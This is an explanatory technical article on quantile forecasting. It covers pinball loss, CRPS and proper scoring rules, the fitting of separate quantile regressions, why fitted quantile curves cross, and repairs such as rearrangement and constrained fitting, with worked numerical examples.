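# Forecasting with Full Conditional Quantile Functions and with Separate Quantile Regressions

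## Quantiles, forecast distributions and the losses used to fit them

A probabilistic forecast gives the possible values of an unknown quantity and their probabilities, whereas a point forecast gives one number. Forecasters issue probabilistic forecasts for electricity demand, river levels, hospital admissions and sales because the people who act on a forecast usually need to know how far off it may be. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, give the example of power-system operators, who have to balance supply and demand without knowing either exactly. Forecasters often express such a forecast as a set of quantiles, the values that the outcome stays at or below with stated probabilities. Quantile regression fits these values to data as functions of inputs such as temperature or time of day. A forecaster can run a separate regression for each quantile of interest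 or fit a single function that returns all of them.

### From a distribution to a conditional quantile function

Suppose an electricity supplier wants to forecast tomorrow's demand Y between 5 and 6 p.m., in megawatt-hours (MWh), using only the forecast temperature x. The distribution function F(y|x) gives the probability that demand is at or below y on a day with temperature x. Air conditioning makes demand higher and harder to predict on hot evenings, so let demand be normally distributed with mean 900 and standard deviation 50 at 30°C, and with mean 700 and standard deviation 20 at 20°C. Then F(950|30) is about 0.84.

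The quantile function runs the other way, from a probability to a value. At quantile level p it returns the demand that the evening stays at or below with probability p. Where a distribution function has jumps or flat stretches it has no exact inverse, so Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, use the standard general definition, the smallest value at which F reaches p. With the inputs written in, this becomes the conditional quantile function:

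Q(p|x) = the smallest y for which F(y|x) ≥ p.

In the example, Q(0.9|30) is 964 MWh and Q(0.9|20) is 726 MWh. The whole function is easy to write here because every quantile of a normal distribution is its mean plus its standard deviation times a fixed number z(p), the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 at level 0.9). The quantiles rise by different amounts between 20°C and 30°C. The median rises by 200 MWh, the 0.9-quantile by about 238 MWh and the 0.1-quantile by about 162 MWh. A regression for the mean would estimate the 200 MWh rise but not how the rise differs across quantiles.

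### Why a decision calls for a quantile

The cleanest case for quantiles comes from inventory theory. A newsvendor buys q papers at cost c each and sells them at price r, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. How many should the newsvendor buy? One more paper costs c for certain, and it brings in r only if demand exceeds q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q). Buying more therefore pays as long as r(1 − F(q)) is greater than c, and the best order satisfies

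F(q) = (r − c)/r.

So the best stock level is the quantile at level (price minus cost)/price. The mean of the distribution does not enter into it.

The newsvendor rule also applies to an electricity supplier, even though its customers draw power whether or not it bought enough. If the supplier buys ahead at c per MWh, covers any shortfall at an emergency price r, and gets nothing for a surplus, then an extra unit costs c and saves r with probability 1 − F(q), as before. With r = $100 and c = $25, the quantile level is 0.75, and on the hot evening the supplier should buy 934 MWh. Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, reach the same rule for floods. If protection costs c per unit of height and water above the protected height does damage l per unit, the best height to protect against is the quantile of the water level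 at 1 − c/l.

The quantile level a user needs depends on prices, which change. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulate a newsvendor whose unit cost varies between 1 and 2. The right level for the first order ranges from 0.8 to 0.9 at a selling price of 10, and from 0.6 to 0.8 at a price of 5. Units added later cost more, so their levels are lower still. A forecaster serving such a user cannot choose a single level in advance, which is some reason to want the whole quantile function.

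### The pinball loss

To fit a quantile to data one needs a loss that is smallest, on average, at that quantile. The pinball loss does this by weighting errors differently on the two sides. For a forecast q and an outcome y it is

ρ(q, y) = p(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q.

At level 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error. At level 0.9, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

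The newsvendor problem gives these same weights. Compared with perfect foresight, the newsvendor loses r − c in profit on each unit of unmet demand and c on each unsold unit. Dividing both losses by the selling price r gives p and 1 − p, where p = (r − c)/r. The pinball loss is therefore the profit lost to imperfect knowledge of demand, as a fraction of the selling price.

To see where its expected value is smallest, raise q a little. With probability F(q) the outcome lies at or below q, and the loss grows at rate 1 − p. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above, and the loss shrinks at rate p. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

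(1 − p)F(q) − p(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − p.

The slope of the expected loss is negative while F(q) is below p and positive once F(q) is above p, so the expected loss reaches its minimum at the p-quantile. Since F never decreases, neither does the slope, so the expected loss is convex in q and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

We can check this by hand with a simpler forecast for the hot evening, in which demand is 820, 860, 900, 940 or 1,000 MWh, each with probability 0.2. We use the supplier's level of 0.75.

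| Forecast q (MWh) | F(q) | Expected pinball loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 860 | 0.4 | 41 |
| 900 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 940 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 24 |

The loss is smallest at 940, the first value at which F reaches 0.75. Between 900 and 940 the slope is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the loss falls by 40 × 0.15 = 6, from 27 to 21. Multiplying the last column by the $100 price gives the average loss in dollars relative to perfect foresight, which is $2,700 for an order of 900 and $2,100 for an order of 940.

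The slope also determines the excess loss from using q instead of the true quantile, which is the integral of F(z) − p from the true quantile to q. Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, approximate it by half the density at the quantile times the squared error. If the 0.9-quantile forecast in the earlier normal example is 10 MWh too high, the expected loss rises by 0.16 MWh on the hot evening, and demand stays at or below the forecast with probability 0.931. On the mild evening the loss rises by 0.35 MWh, and the probability is 0.963. The error in probability is therefore twice as large on the mild evening, and its square four times as large, while the excess pinball loss only about doubles. Chen and Li conclude that the plain loss gives too little weight to inputs with narrow distributions when the aim is the right probability at every input, so they multiply it by an estimate of the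 density. Whether this weighting is appropriate depends on how the forecast is used. For the newsvendor, the unweighted loss is correct because it measures the financial cost of forecast errors.

### One loss for the whole distribution

A forecaster who issues a full distribution needs a loss for all of it at once. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's distribution function with the one that perfect knowledge would have given, a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

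CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z the forecast contains a probability for the event "demand is at most z", and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of all these probabilities.

It also has a second form, which *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) sets beside the first:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ ρ(Q(p), y) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

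A squared distance between probabilities can equal a sum of tilted absolute errors in MWh because both measure the region between the forecast's curve and the step. The first form slices this region by demand and the second by probability. A value z above the outcome y lies between y and Q(p) for every level p greater than F(z), and at each such level it contributes 1 − p to the pinball loss. Integrating 1 − p from F(z) to 1 gives (1 − F(z))²/2. A value z below the outcome contributes p at each level up to F(z), which gives F(z)²/2. These totals are half the squared differences in the first form, which explains the factor of 2.

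With the five-point forecast and an actual demand of 940 MWh, the first form gives 1.6 + 6.4 + 14.4 + 2.4 = 24.8. The second gives 2 × (2.4 + 4.8 + 4.0 + 0 + 1.2), which is again 24.8. The unit is MWh, as for the demand itself. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that for a forecast of a single value the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so a bare forecast of 900 would score 40 on the same evening. They also give a closed form for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With u = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ the standard normal density and distribution function, it is

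CRPS = σ [u(2Φ(u) − 1) + 2φ(u) − 1/√π],

or 23.8 for the normal forecast of the hot evening. For most other distributions one has to approximate. Van Belle and colleagues replace the integral over levels with a sum over 100 of them, from 0.005 to 0.995, and put the factor of 2 inside the score for each quantile, a difference of notation only.

In its second form, the CRPS is twice the newsvendor's average loss, per unit of selling price, over cost-to-price ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1. Laio and Tamea worry that users with different ratios may rank the same two forecasts differently, and they prefer to plot the expected cost against the ratio. The average CRPS is the area under that curve before they rescale it, so a lower average CRPS does not guarantee a lower cost at a particular user's ratio.

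### Proper scoring rules

A score that a forecaster can improve by misreporting is a poor judge and a worse fitting criterion. A scoring rule S, with lower values better, is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution G can do no better on average than to report G:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y follows G.

A score is strictly proper if only G attains the minimum. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality is reversed. Most later work treats scores as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The pinball loss is proper for the quantile at its level, by the slope argument above, and a sum of pinball losses is proper for a list of quantiles.

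The CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. If Y has distribution G, the event "Y is at most z" has probability G(z), so the expected squared error of a stated probability F(z) is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when F(z) = G(z). Integrating over z shows that reporting F instead of G raises the expected CRPS by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, which is zero only if the two distributions agree.

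Gneiting and Raftery show that the squared distance between Q(p) and the outcome, averaged over all levels, is an improper score. On the hot evening, the correct normal forecast has an expected score of 5,000, while a forecast that puts all its probability on 900 MWh has 2,500, and lower is better. A model fitted by minimizing this score would therefore learn to produce forecasts with no uncertainty.

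The same thing happens with real data. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each a set of five runs of a weather model, and turned each set into a normal distribution centred on the average of the runs. The spread of the runs was too small, with typical errors 1.55 times as large, so they looked for the best factor to multiply it by. The CRPS was best at a factor of 1.62, and three other proper scores were best at factors between 1.84 and 2.41. The improper "linear score", which simply rewards a high forecast density at the outcome, was best at 0.05, a factor that would have shrunk an already overconfident forecast almost to a point.

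Strictly proper scores can be used to fit forecasting models as well as to evaluate forecasts. If a model can represent the true distribution, then under standard conditions the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones as the amount of data grows.

### Two routes to the quantiles

A forecaster can use past temperatures and demands in two ways. The older way is to choose the quantile levels first. An ordinary sample quantile solves a simple minimization problem, which *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended to linear models. The supplier chooses a level, say 0.9, and finds the line a + bx with the smallest total pinball loss at that level over the past days. Each additional level needs another fit, with its own a and b.

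The alternative is to choose a form for the whole function, for instance

Q(p|x) = a + bx + (c + dx)z(p),

and to fit its four parameters once, by minimizing the average CRPS. Van Belle and colleagues take this route with a more flexible form, and they object to fixed levels on the grounds that a level left out of training generally needs a new fit, and that the fitted quantiles can come out in the wrong order.

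By the pinball identity, fitting 99 separate lines at levels 0.01 to 0.99 also comes close to minimizing the CRPS. The two methods differ in the set of functions they can fit. At any fixed level, the four-parameter form is a straight line in x, so 99 free lines, with 198 parameters, can always match its total pinball loss on the past data at those levels and will usually beat it. They can also follow changes in the shape of the distribution that the four-parameter form rules out. But part of that advantage may come from fitting noise, and no constraint keeps the 0.90 line below the 0.91 line at every temperature.

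## Fitting each level separately, and why the curves cross

Each regression is fitted independently of the others, so the predicted quantile at a lower level can exceed the one at a higher level for the same inputs. Statisticians call this quantile crossing.

### One level as a linear program

The pinball loss has a kink at zero, so there is no simple formula for the best line a + bx at level p, as there is in least squares. The standard approach splits each residual into a positive and a negative part,

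yᵢ − (a + bxᵢ) = uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0,

and chooses a, b and all the u's and v's to minimize

Σ [p uᵢ + (1 − p) vᵢ].

At the optimum, at least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is zero. The constraints allow both to be positive, but lowering both by one unit leaves their difference unchanged and reduces the objective by p + (1 − p) = 1. The objective then equals the total pinball loss. Since the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, this is a linear program, and any general-purpose solver can handle it. R-bloggers' *Quantile Regression (home made)* (2018) solves it for data on rents and floor areas. At level 0.3 the solver returns a line with intercept 148.95 euros and slope 3.29 euros per unit of area, and the dedicated command in the statistical language R gives the same numbers.

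If a linear program has an optimum, at least one lies at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Here a corner is a line that passes exactly through as many data points as it has parameters, which is two for a straight line. The simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner, while interior-point methods approach the optimum from inside the region. Koenker's *Quantile Regression in R* suggests interior-point methods for more than a few thousand observations, but even the simplex method is fast. The *User's Guide* for the statistics package EViews reports that a median regression with 16 inputs and 198,377 observations took under 7.5 seconds on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4. Sometimes several lines tie for the minimum. *The Quantreg FAQ*, which accompanies Koenker's R package, calls this harmless because, as the number of observations n grows, the differences between tied solutions shrink like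 1/n, faster than the statistical uncertainty, which shrinks like 1/√n.

About a fraction p of the data lies below the fitted line, for the same reason that the expected pinball loss is smallest at the p-quantile. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the resulting bound: if N of the n points lie strictly below a fit with k parameters, then p lies between N/n and (N + k)/n. With 235 points and a straight line at level 0.9, N must be 210 or 211. The bound holds for the whole sample, but the share below the line at a particular x can be quite different.

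### What the slopes mean

The slope at level p is the change in the p-quantile of the outcome for one more unit of x. Koenker illustrates this with data that Ernst Engel published in 1857 on the incomes and food spending of 235 Belgian working-class households.

| Level | Slope on income | Fitted food spending at mean income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.343 | 462 |
| 0.25 | 0.474 | 561 |
| 0.50 | 0.560 | 632 |
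| 0.75 | 0.644 | 695 |
| 0.95 | 0.709 | 761 |

An extra 100 francs of income goes with 34 francs more at the 0.05-quantile of food spending and 71 francs more at the 0.95-quantile, so food spending varies more among richer households. The slopes describe the distribution at each income and do not follow individual households. To conclude that a household at the 0.95-quantile would spend 71 of its next 100 francs on food, we must assume that it would keep its place in the ranking as its income rose. Koenker discusses this assumption for medical and social treatments, where it is called rank invariance.

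Straight lines that spread apart as income rises must cross at some lower income. In Engel's data, the mean income is about 982 francs, and the fitted lines for the 0.50 and 0.75 quantiles cross at roughly 225 francs, as do those for the 0.05 and 0.25 quantiles. Below that income, each pair of fitted quantiles is in the wrong order.

### Lines with different slopes must meet

Suppose the fitted median is 10 + 2x and the fitted 0.9-quantile is 12 + 1.5x. At x = 0 the 0.9-quantile is 2 higher, and the gap shrinks by 0.5 for each unit increase in x. The lines meet at x = 4, where both equal 18. At x = 6 the 0.9-quantile is 21, which is below the median of 22. In general, the lines a₁ + b₁x and a₂ + b₂x meet at x = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂), and the crossing matters only if a forecaster needs a forecast beyond that point.

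If x can take any value, linear quantiles that are ordered everywhere must be parallel. The input can then shift the whole distribution up or down but can't change its width or shape, which rules out most of what makes quantile regression interesting. *Model-aware Quantile Regression for Discrete Data* (2018) points out that the requirement is much weaker when x has a limited range. The gap between two lines changes linearly with x, so if the lines are in the right order at both ends of the range, they are in the right order in between. If x can be any number from zero upwards, the line for the higher level needs an intercept and a slope at least as large as those of the line for the lower level.

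The electricity example has the same limitation. Demand had a standard deviation of 20 MWh at 20°C and 50 MWh at 30°C, and a straight line through these values reaches zero at 13.3°C. All the quantile lines meet at that temperature, at 567 MWh. On colder evenings their order reverses, so the true quantiles cannot follow them there. Using a single formula for all levels therefore does not by itself prevent crossing, because the four-parameter form a + bx + (c + dx)z(p) is a valid quantile function only where c + dx is not negative.

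Time series forecasters run into crossing more often than they might expect, because they commonly use yesterday's outcome as an input. Koenker concedes that if the slope on this lagged outcome depends on the quantile level, the quantiles must change order somewhere in the range of the series, so the linear model is at best a local approximation. One way to avoid crossing is to transform the inputs. If the higher levels put more weight on x², which is never negative, the curves can spread out in both directions without meeting.

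### Why the order holds at the mean input

At the mean of the inputs, fitted linear quantiles are always in order. EViews credits the result to Bassett and Koenker, who published it in 1982, and the proof takes only a few lines. The pinball loss at level p can be written as p(y − q) + max(q − y, 0). Let m be the average fitted value of a line over the n data points, which is also its height at the mean input, and let W be the sum of its overshoots max(q − y, 0). Its total loss at level p is then np(ȳ − m) + W, where ȳ is the average outcome. Now take two levels p < r. The line fitted at p has the smallest loss at p, and the line fitted at r has the smallest loss at r:

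−np·m(p) + W(p) ≤ −np·m(r) + W(r)

−nr·m(r) + W(r) ≤ −nr·m(p) + W(p)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the W's and leaves (r − p)(m(r) − m(p)) ≥ 0, so m(r) is at least m(p). This is why the fitted spending in the last column of the Engel table had to increase. The proof uses only the average fitted value, so it also covers curves. If both fits reach the minimum over the same set of curves, their averages over the data are in the right order, though the curves may still cross at individual inputs.

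The fitted lines are less certain away from the mean of x, because an error in the slope has a larger effect there and few observations are available to correct it. If the true lines are parallel, the variance of a fitted quantile is proportional to 1 + d², where d is the distance of x from its mean in standard deviations. If demand has a standard deviation of 50 MWh at every temperature, the true 0.90 and 0.91 lines are 3.0 MWh apart. If the supplier has data from 1,000 past evenings, the standard error of the fitted gap, by the usual large-sample formula, is 0.9 MWh at the mean temperature, 2.1 MWh two standard deviations away and 2.9 MWh three standard deviations away. The chance that the two fitted lines are in the wrong order is then about 8% at two standard deviations and 16% at three. The median and the 0.9-quantile are 64 MWh apart, so their fitted lines would practically never cross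 at these temperatures.

Closely spaced levels cross far more easily than a few well-separated ones. In *On monotonicity of regression quantile functions*, Neocleous and Portnoy (2008) consider the linear fit at every level between 0 and 1. At every input outside a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the mean input, the fitted quantile function decreases somewhere as the level rises. Fitting only a grid of levels and interpolating between them gives a function that, for suitable grid spacings, is strictly increasing with probability approaching one.

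### Noise, wrong forms and extrapolation

These calculations assumed that the true quantiles are straight lines, in which case the fitted lines stop crossing once there is enough data. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2006), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish this case from one in which the lines would cross even with unlimited data because the chosen form is too far from the true quantiles.

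A small example shows how the wrong functional form can make the curves cross. Let x be 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The outcome is uniform between −50 and 50 when x = 0, and between −6 and 6 otherwise. The lines with the smallest expected pinball loss are −15 + 9x at level 0.25 and 15 − 9x at level 0.75.

| x | True quartiles | Best lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 and 25 | −15 and 15 |
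| 1 | −3 and 3 | −6 and 6 |
| 2 | −3 and 3 | 3 and −3 |

The outcome falls below the upper line with probability 0.65 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 0.25 at x = 2. Weighted by how often each x occurs, these average exactly 0.75, yet at x = 2 the upper-quartile line lies below the lower-quartile line. This is also the rarest input, so the large error there adds little to the average loss. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2006), in *Quantile regression under misspecification*, show that each line is still a weighted least-squares approximation to the true quantile function. But even good approximations to two ordered curves can cross.

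Adding x² as a second input would fit all three pairs of quartiles exactly. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend a rich set of transformed inputs for this reason. But more inputs mean more parameters to estimate, which makes the estimates noisier. In the simulations in *Bayesian Quantile Regression with Subset Selection* (2023), conventional separate fits crossed often, especially when there were many inputs and the spread of the outcome varied strongly with them. With limited data, a forecaster who adds inputs to fix crossing caused by a wrong functional form can therefore introduce crossing caused by noise.

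Extrapolation makes both worse. Past the last observation, no data constrain the lines, and the effect of any difference in slope, real or spurious, grows with distance. A model with a time trend extrapolates in every forecast it makes. Curves can also cross within the range of the data, near an edge where the distribution changes shape. Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, fits 100 quantiles of pupils' test scores given their earlier scores and finds crossing mainly among pupils with high earlier scores. These pupils are bunched near the maximum of the scale, where the true quantiles lie close together.

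Flexible learners may fit differently shaped curves at different quantile levels, so the curves can cross. *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (2019) notes that this can happen with methods that fit a function by minimizing the pinball loss, even when the user chooses the same settings at every level. Neighbourhood methods with the same settings at every level avoid crossing because they take all the quantiles from one sample of past outcomes at similar inputs, and within one sample the 0.9-quantile is never below the median. If the user tunes the neighbourhood size separately for each level, the quantiles come from different samples and can cross.

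Quantile curves fitted separately by pinball loss do not always cross. With a single yes/no input, a regression with an intercept splits the data into two groups and returns the sample quantiles of each, so the fits stay in order. *An Exact Pointwise Characterization for Total Variation Denoising in Quantile Regression* (2026) establishes that separate total variation denoising fits also never cross if they use the same penalty. This method fits a sequence of values with a penalty on the absolute size of each jump, which produces flat stretches. Fits from second-order trend filtering, a related method that produces sloping segments, can cross.

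### Training one network on several levels

A neural network that learns all the levels at once can still produce quantile curves that cross. In the usual design, the early layers turn the inputs x into a list of features h(x), and a final layer, the quantile head, returns one number per level. The output for level p is a(p) + b(p)·h(x), and training minimizes the sum of the pinball losses. With the features held fixed, this is a set of linear quantile regressions on h(x), each with its own intercept and slopes. As before, two levels with different slopes will cross for some values of the features.

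Adding up the losses does little to prevent crossing. If the levels shared no parameters, minimizing the sum would give exactly the separate fits. Shared features make the levels influence one another, but no term in the loss compares two outputs. The loss discourages crossing only indirectly, because swapping two crossed outputs at a training point would lower it by the difference in levels times the size of the overlap. For the levels 0.90 and 0.91, that is a hundredth of the overlap, which other errors can easily outweigh, and the loss does not penalize crossing at all at inputs outside the training data. According to Chang, existing neural versions therefore sort the outputs afterwards or use special architectures.

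### What goes wrong when quantiles cross

At x = 6 in the earlier example, the median was 22 and the 0.9-quantile was 21. The outcome should fall between them with probability 0.4, but the interval from 22 to 21 has a width of −1 and contains nothing. Dividing the probability by the width, the usual rough estimate of the density, gives −0.4. If a higher selling price raised the right level for a newsvendor from 0.5 to 0.9, the optimal order based on these quantiles would fall from 22 to 21, even though running out had become more expensive.

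Crossing also causes problems for simulation. To draw random outcomes from a quantile function, one picks a level uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the quantile at that level. If the quantiles cross, the draws still have a distribution, but its quantiles differ from the ones the forecaster published. Schmidt and Zhu (2016), in *Quantile Spacings*, add that comparisons between quantiles mean little at inputs where the curves cross.

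Crossing can also affect the standard errors. One common method estimates the density at each observation from the gap between two fitted quantiles at nearby levels. This gap is sure to be positive only at the mean input, according to EViews. Koenker's R package sets negative densities to zero. According to *The Quantreg FAQ*, this makes the standard errors somewhat too large, so it is generally harmless unless negative values make up a large share of the sample.

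### The case for separate fits

People still fit each level separately, mainly because they do not have to decide in advance how the levels are related. Some inputs raise the upper quantiles and lower the lower ones. Koenker recalls a study of 1.2 million medfly lifetimes in which one sex survived better at early ages and the other at later ages. Many standard survival models cannot represent this because they give sex a single effect that has the same sign at every age. Separate regressions can represent it because the coefficient on sex can change sign between a low quantile of lifetime and a high one.

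Koenker also compares methods for growth charts using the heights of 2,305 Finnish children, each measured about 20 times. The established method modelled the whole distribution at each age. It assumed that a power transformation would make heights normally distributed, and it let the power, centre and spread vary smoothly with age. Its default settings smoothed too much. Far more flexible settings brought its curves close to those from quantile regression, but the estimated power then varied erratically with age, and the growth rates of older children were much more variable than those from quantile regression. Assuming a form for the whole distribution helped rather little here, though different smoothing choices might have narrowed the difference.

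Separate fits are also insensitive to changes in outcomes far from the quantile being fitted. If an outcome above the fitted line moves further up, the line stays where it is. In Engel's data, two households with unusually low food spending tilt the least-squares line so much that its intercept is above those of all the plotted quantile lines. A model for the whole function is somewhat more sensitive to such changes, because parameters shared across levels respond to data from every level.

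In large samples the estimated coefficients are approximately normal, and standard software provides standard errors, bootstrap methods and confidence intervals. For the median slope in Engel's data, Koenker obtains a confidence interval from 0.487 to 0.602. The theory also gives the joint distribution of the coefficients at several levels, so one can test whether the slopes are equal. If they are, parallel lines are enough, and these don't cross. *Non-crossing convex quantile regression* (2022) cautions that constraints that force the curves to stay in order may disturb the share of observations below each curve, which a separate fit gets right.

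Crossing can also warn a forecaster that the model is misspecified. Schmidt and Zhu regard it as perhaps the most extreme symptom of a wrong linear form. *Bootstrap inference for quantile-based modal regression* (2020) likewise treats a large number of crossings as a sign of misspecification, but accepts that a few can occur under a correct model. In the three-point example, the crossed quartiles at x = 2 would alert a forecaster to a problem that the overall share of 75% does not reveal. A model that keeps its quantiles in order by construction would not give this warning, however badly it fitted. But lines can also fit badly where they don't cross. In the same example, the two lines are in the right order at the other two points, but the interval between them is 40% too narrow at x = 0 and twice as wide as it should be at x = 1.

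## Repairing crossed quantiles at chosen levels

A forecaster who publishes quantiles needs them in increasing order, whatever made them cross. The simplest repair is to sort the predictions without changing the fitted models. Other methods enforce the order during fitting.

### Rearrangement

At x = 6 in the earlier example, the fitted median was 22 and the fitted 0.9-quantile was 21, so rearrangement swaps them. With more levels, the forecaster sorts all the predictions for a given input and assigns the smallest to the lowest level, the next smallest to the next level, and so on.

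Chernozhukov and colleagues define the operation for a whole fitted curve Q̂(p|x). Outcomes simulated from the curve by drawing random levels, as described earlier, have a distribution even if the curve falls in places. Its distribution function is

F̂(y|x) = the share of levels p between 0 and 1 at which Q̂(p|x) ≤ y.

The rearranged curve Q̂*(p|x) is the quantile function of this distribution, so it can't decrease. In practice one evaluates Q̂ on a fine grid of evenly spaced levels and sorts the values.

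Sorting can change more of the curve than the part that falls. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the example 5(p + sin(2πp)/π), which rises to 3.04 at level 1/3, falls to 1.96 at level 2/3 and then rises to 5. Values between 1.96 and 3.04 occur at three different levels, so the rearranged curve differs from the original over most of the range from about 0.14 to 0.86 and matches it outside that range.

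Their main theorem for finite samples is that sorting never moves the estimate further from the true quantile function Q. For every input x and every power r ≥ 1,

∫ |Q̂*(p|x) − Q(p|x)|ʳ dp ≤ ∫ |Q̂(p|x) − Q(p|x)|ʳ dp,

and the largest error over all levels doesn't increase either. For r > 1 the inequality is strict if Q̂ falls over some stretch of levels while Q rises throughout. The result holds for any sample size and any method of estimation.

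The case of two levels and squared errors shows why. Let the true quantiles be a < b and the fitted ones q₁ > q₂. Swapping the fitted values reduces the sum of squared errors by

(q₁ − a)² + (q₂ − b)² − (q₂ − a)² − (q₁ − b)² = 2(q₁ − q₂)(b − a),

which is positive. If the true values are 20 and 24, the sum falls from 13 to 5. A longer list can be sorted by a series of such swaps. But the theorem concerns all levels together, and a single level can get worse. If the true values were 22 and 30, the fitted median would have been exactly right before the swap and would be 1 too low after it.

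Isotonic regression instead replaces the crossed values with their average, here 21.5 at both levels. For two levels, sorting gives a smaller squared error than averaging whenever the true gap is more than half the overlap. Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise prefer sorting (rearrangement) for steep functions, as quantile functions typically are, and isotonic regression for nearly flat ones.

If the fitted curves approach an increasing function as the data grow, sorting doesn't change their large-sample distribution to first order, so a forecaster can keep the standard errors and bootstrap intervals from the original fits. If a wrong functional form makes the curves cross even with unlimited data, the sorted and unsorted curves approach different limits. Chernozhukov and colleagues use this difference to test the functional form, rejecting it if a confidence band around the whole unsorted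 curve fails to contain the sorted curve at some input. A forecaster can therefore sort the predictions and still use the crossing as a warning.

### Sorting and the pinball loss

Sorting also lowers the pinball loss, and it does so for every possible outcome. Recall that the loss equals max(q − y, 0) + p(y − q), and suppose the fitted values at levels p₁ < p₂ are q₁ > q₂. The two maxima have the same sum before and after a swap, because they don't depend on the levels. Only the terms −p₁q₁ − p₂q₂ change, to −p₁q₂ − p₂q₁, so the summed loss falls by

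(p₂ − p₁)(q₁ − q₂).

The reduction does not depend on the outcome y. For the values 22 and 21 at levels 0.5 and 0.9, it is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

| Outcome | Loss before the swap | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 21.5 | 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
| 25 | 1.5 + 3.6 = 5.1 | 2.0 + 2.7 = 4.7 |

Sorting crossed quantiles therefore also improves the CRPS when a forecaster approximates it from evenly spaced levels, as Berrisch and Ziel (2021) do in *CRPS Learning*. Because sorting improves the score even when the underlying model is poor, a better score after sorting is not evidence that the model is good.

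The result depends on equal weights. With an outcome of 25, the swap raises the loss at the median from 1.5 to 2.0 and lowers the loss at level 0.9 from 3.6 to 2.7. If the median counts three times as much, the weighted total rises from 8.1 to 8.7. With weights w₁ and w₂, a swap is sure not to raise the loss only if

p₁/p₂ ≤ w₂/w₁ ≤ (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂).

For levels 0.5 and 0.9, the weight at 0.9 must be between 0.56 and 5 times the weight at the median. Outcomes above both forecasts set the lower limit, and outcomes below both set the upper limit.

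One reason to use unequal weights is that an unweighted sum of losses puts most emphasis on the middle levels. Liu and Wu (2011), in *Simultaneous multiple non-crossing quantile regression estimation using kernel constraints*, point out that for a standard normal outcome the expected loss at the true quantile is 0.40 at the median but only 0.18 at level 0.9. They suggest dividing each loss by its expected value under a normal distribution. These weights satisfy the condition above at every pair of levels, so sorting remains safe.

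### What sorting leaves unrepaired

Sorting only reorders the estimates, so it adds no information about the outcome. If noise has pushed all the upper quantiles too low, they stay too low. Rodrigues and Fan (2017), in *Regression Adjustment for Noncrossing Bayesian Quantile Regression*, repair crossed quantiles by fitting each level and then smoothing across levels with a Gaussian process, a flexible model for an unknown function. Each quantile estimate then also uses information from neighbouring levels.

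After sorting, the regression coefficients also no longer describe the forecast quantiles where the fitted lines have crossed. In the example with the lines 10 + 2x and 12 + 1.5x, the sorted 0.9-quantile has slope 1.5 up to x = 4 and slope 2 beyond it. A researcher who reports 1.5 as the effect of x on the 0.9-quantile is therefore giving the wrong slope for the forecast beyond x = 4.

Sorting does not make a forecast calibrated either. In the three-point example of the previous section, sorting happens to give the true quartiles at x = 2, but it leaves the intervals at the other two points as wrong as before. It also raises the overall share of outcomes below the upper curve from the correct 0.75 to 0.80.

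Chang objects that sorted estimates no longer minimize the quantile loss. This can be true of a single level, but the total loss across levels is lower on the fitting data than any set of straight lines could achieve, because the sorted curves have bends. Chang's stronger objection is that sorting reconstructs the forecast rather than adjusting it when crossings are widespread. With 100 levels, more than 80% of observations can have at least one crossed pair of neighbouring quantiles.

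### Fitting all levels under constraints

Bondell, Reich and Wang (2010), in *Noncrossing quantile regression curve estimation*, fit the quantiles at all the chosen levels together. They minimize the sum of the pinball losses while requiring each quantile to be at least as high as the one at the next lower level. Lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so the method imposes this order only over a bounded region, with each input rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

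Requiring the right order at each of n observations would take n constraints for every pair of neighbouring levels. Bondell and colleagues need only one. The gap between two neighbouring quantiles is itself linear,

g₀ + g₁x₁ + … + g_K x_K,

and it is smallest where every input with a negative coefficient equals 1 and every other input equals 0. The quantiles are therefore in order throughout the region exactly when g₀ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the negative coefficients. For the lines 10 + 2x and 12 + 1.5x with x between 0 and 6, the rescaled gap is 2 − 3x, which violates the constraint. If x runs only from 0 to 4, the gap is 2 − 2x, which just satisfies it. The problem remains a linear program.

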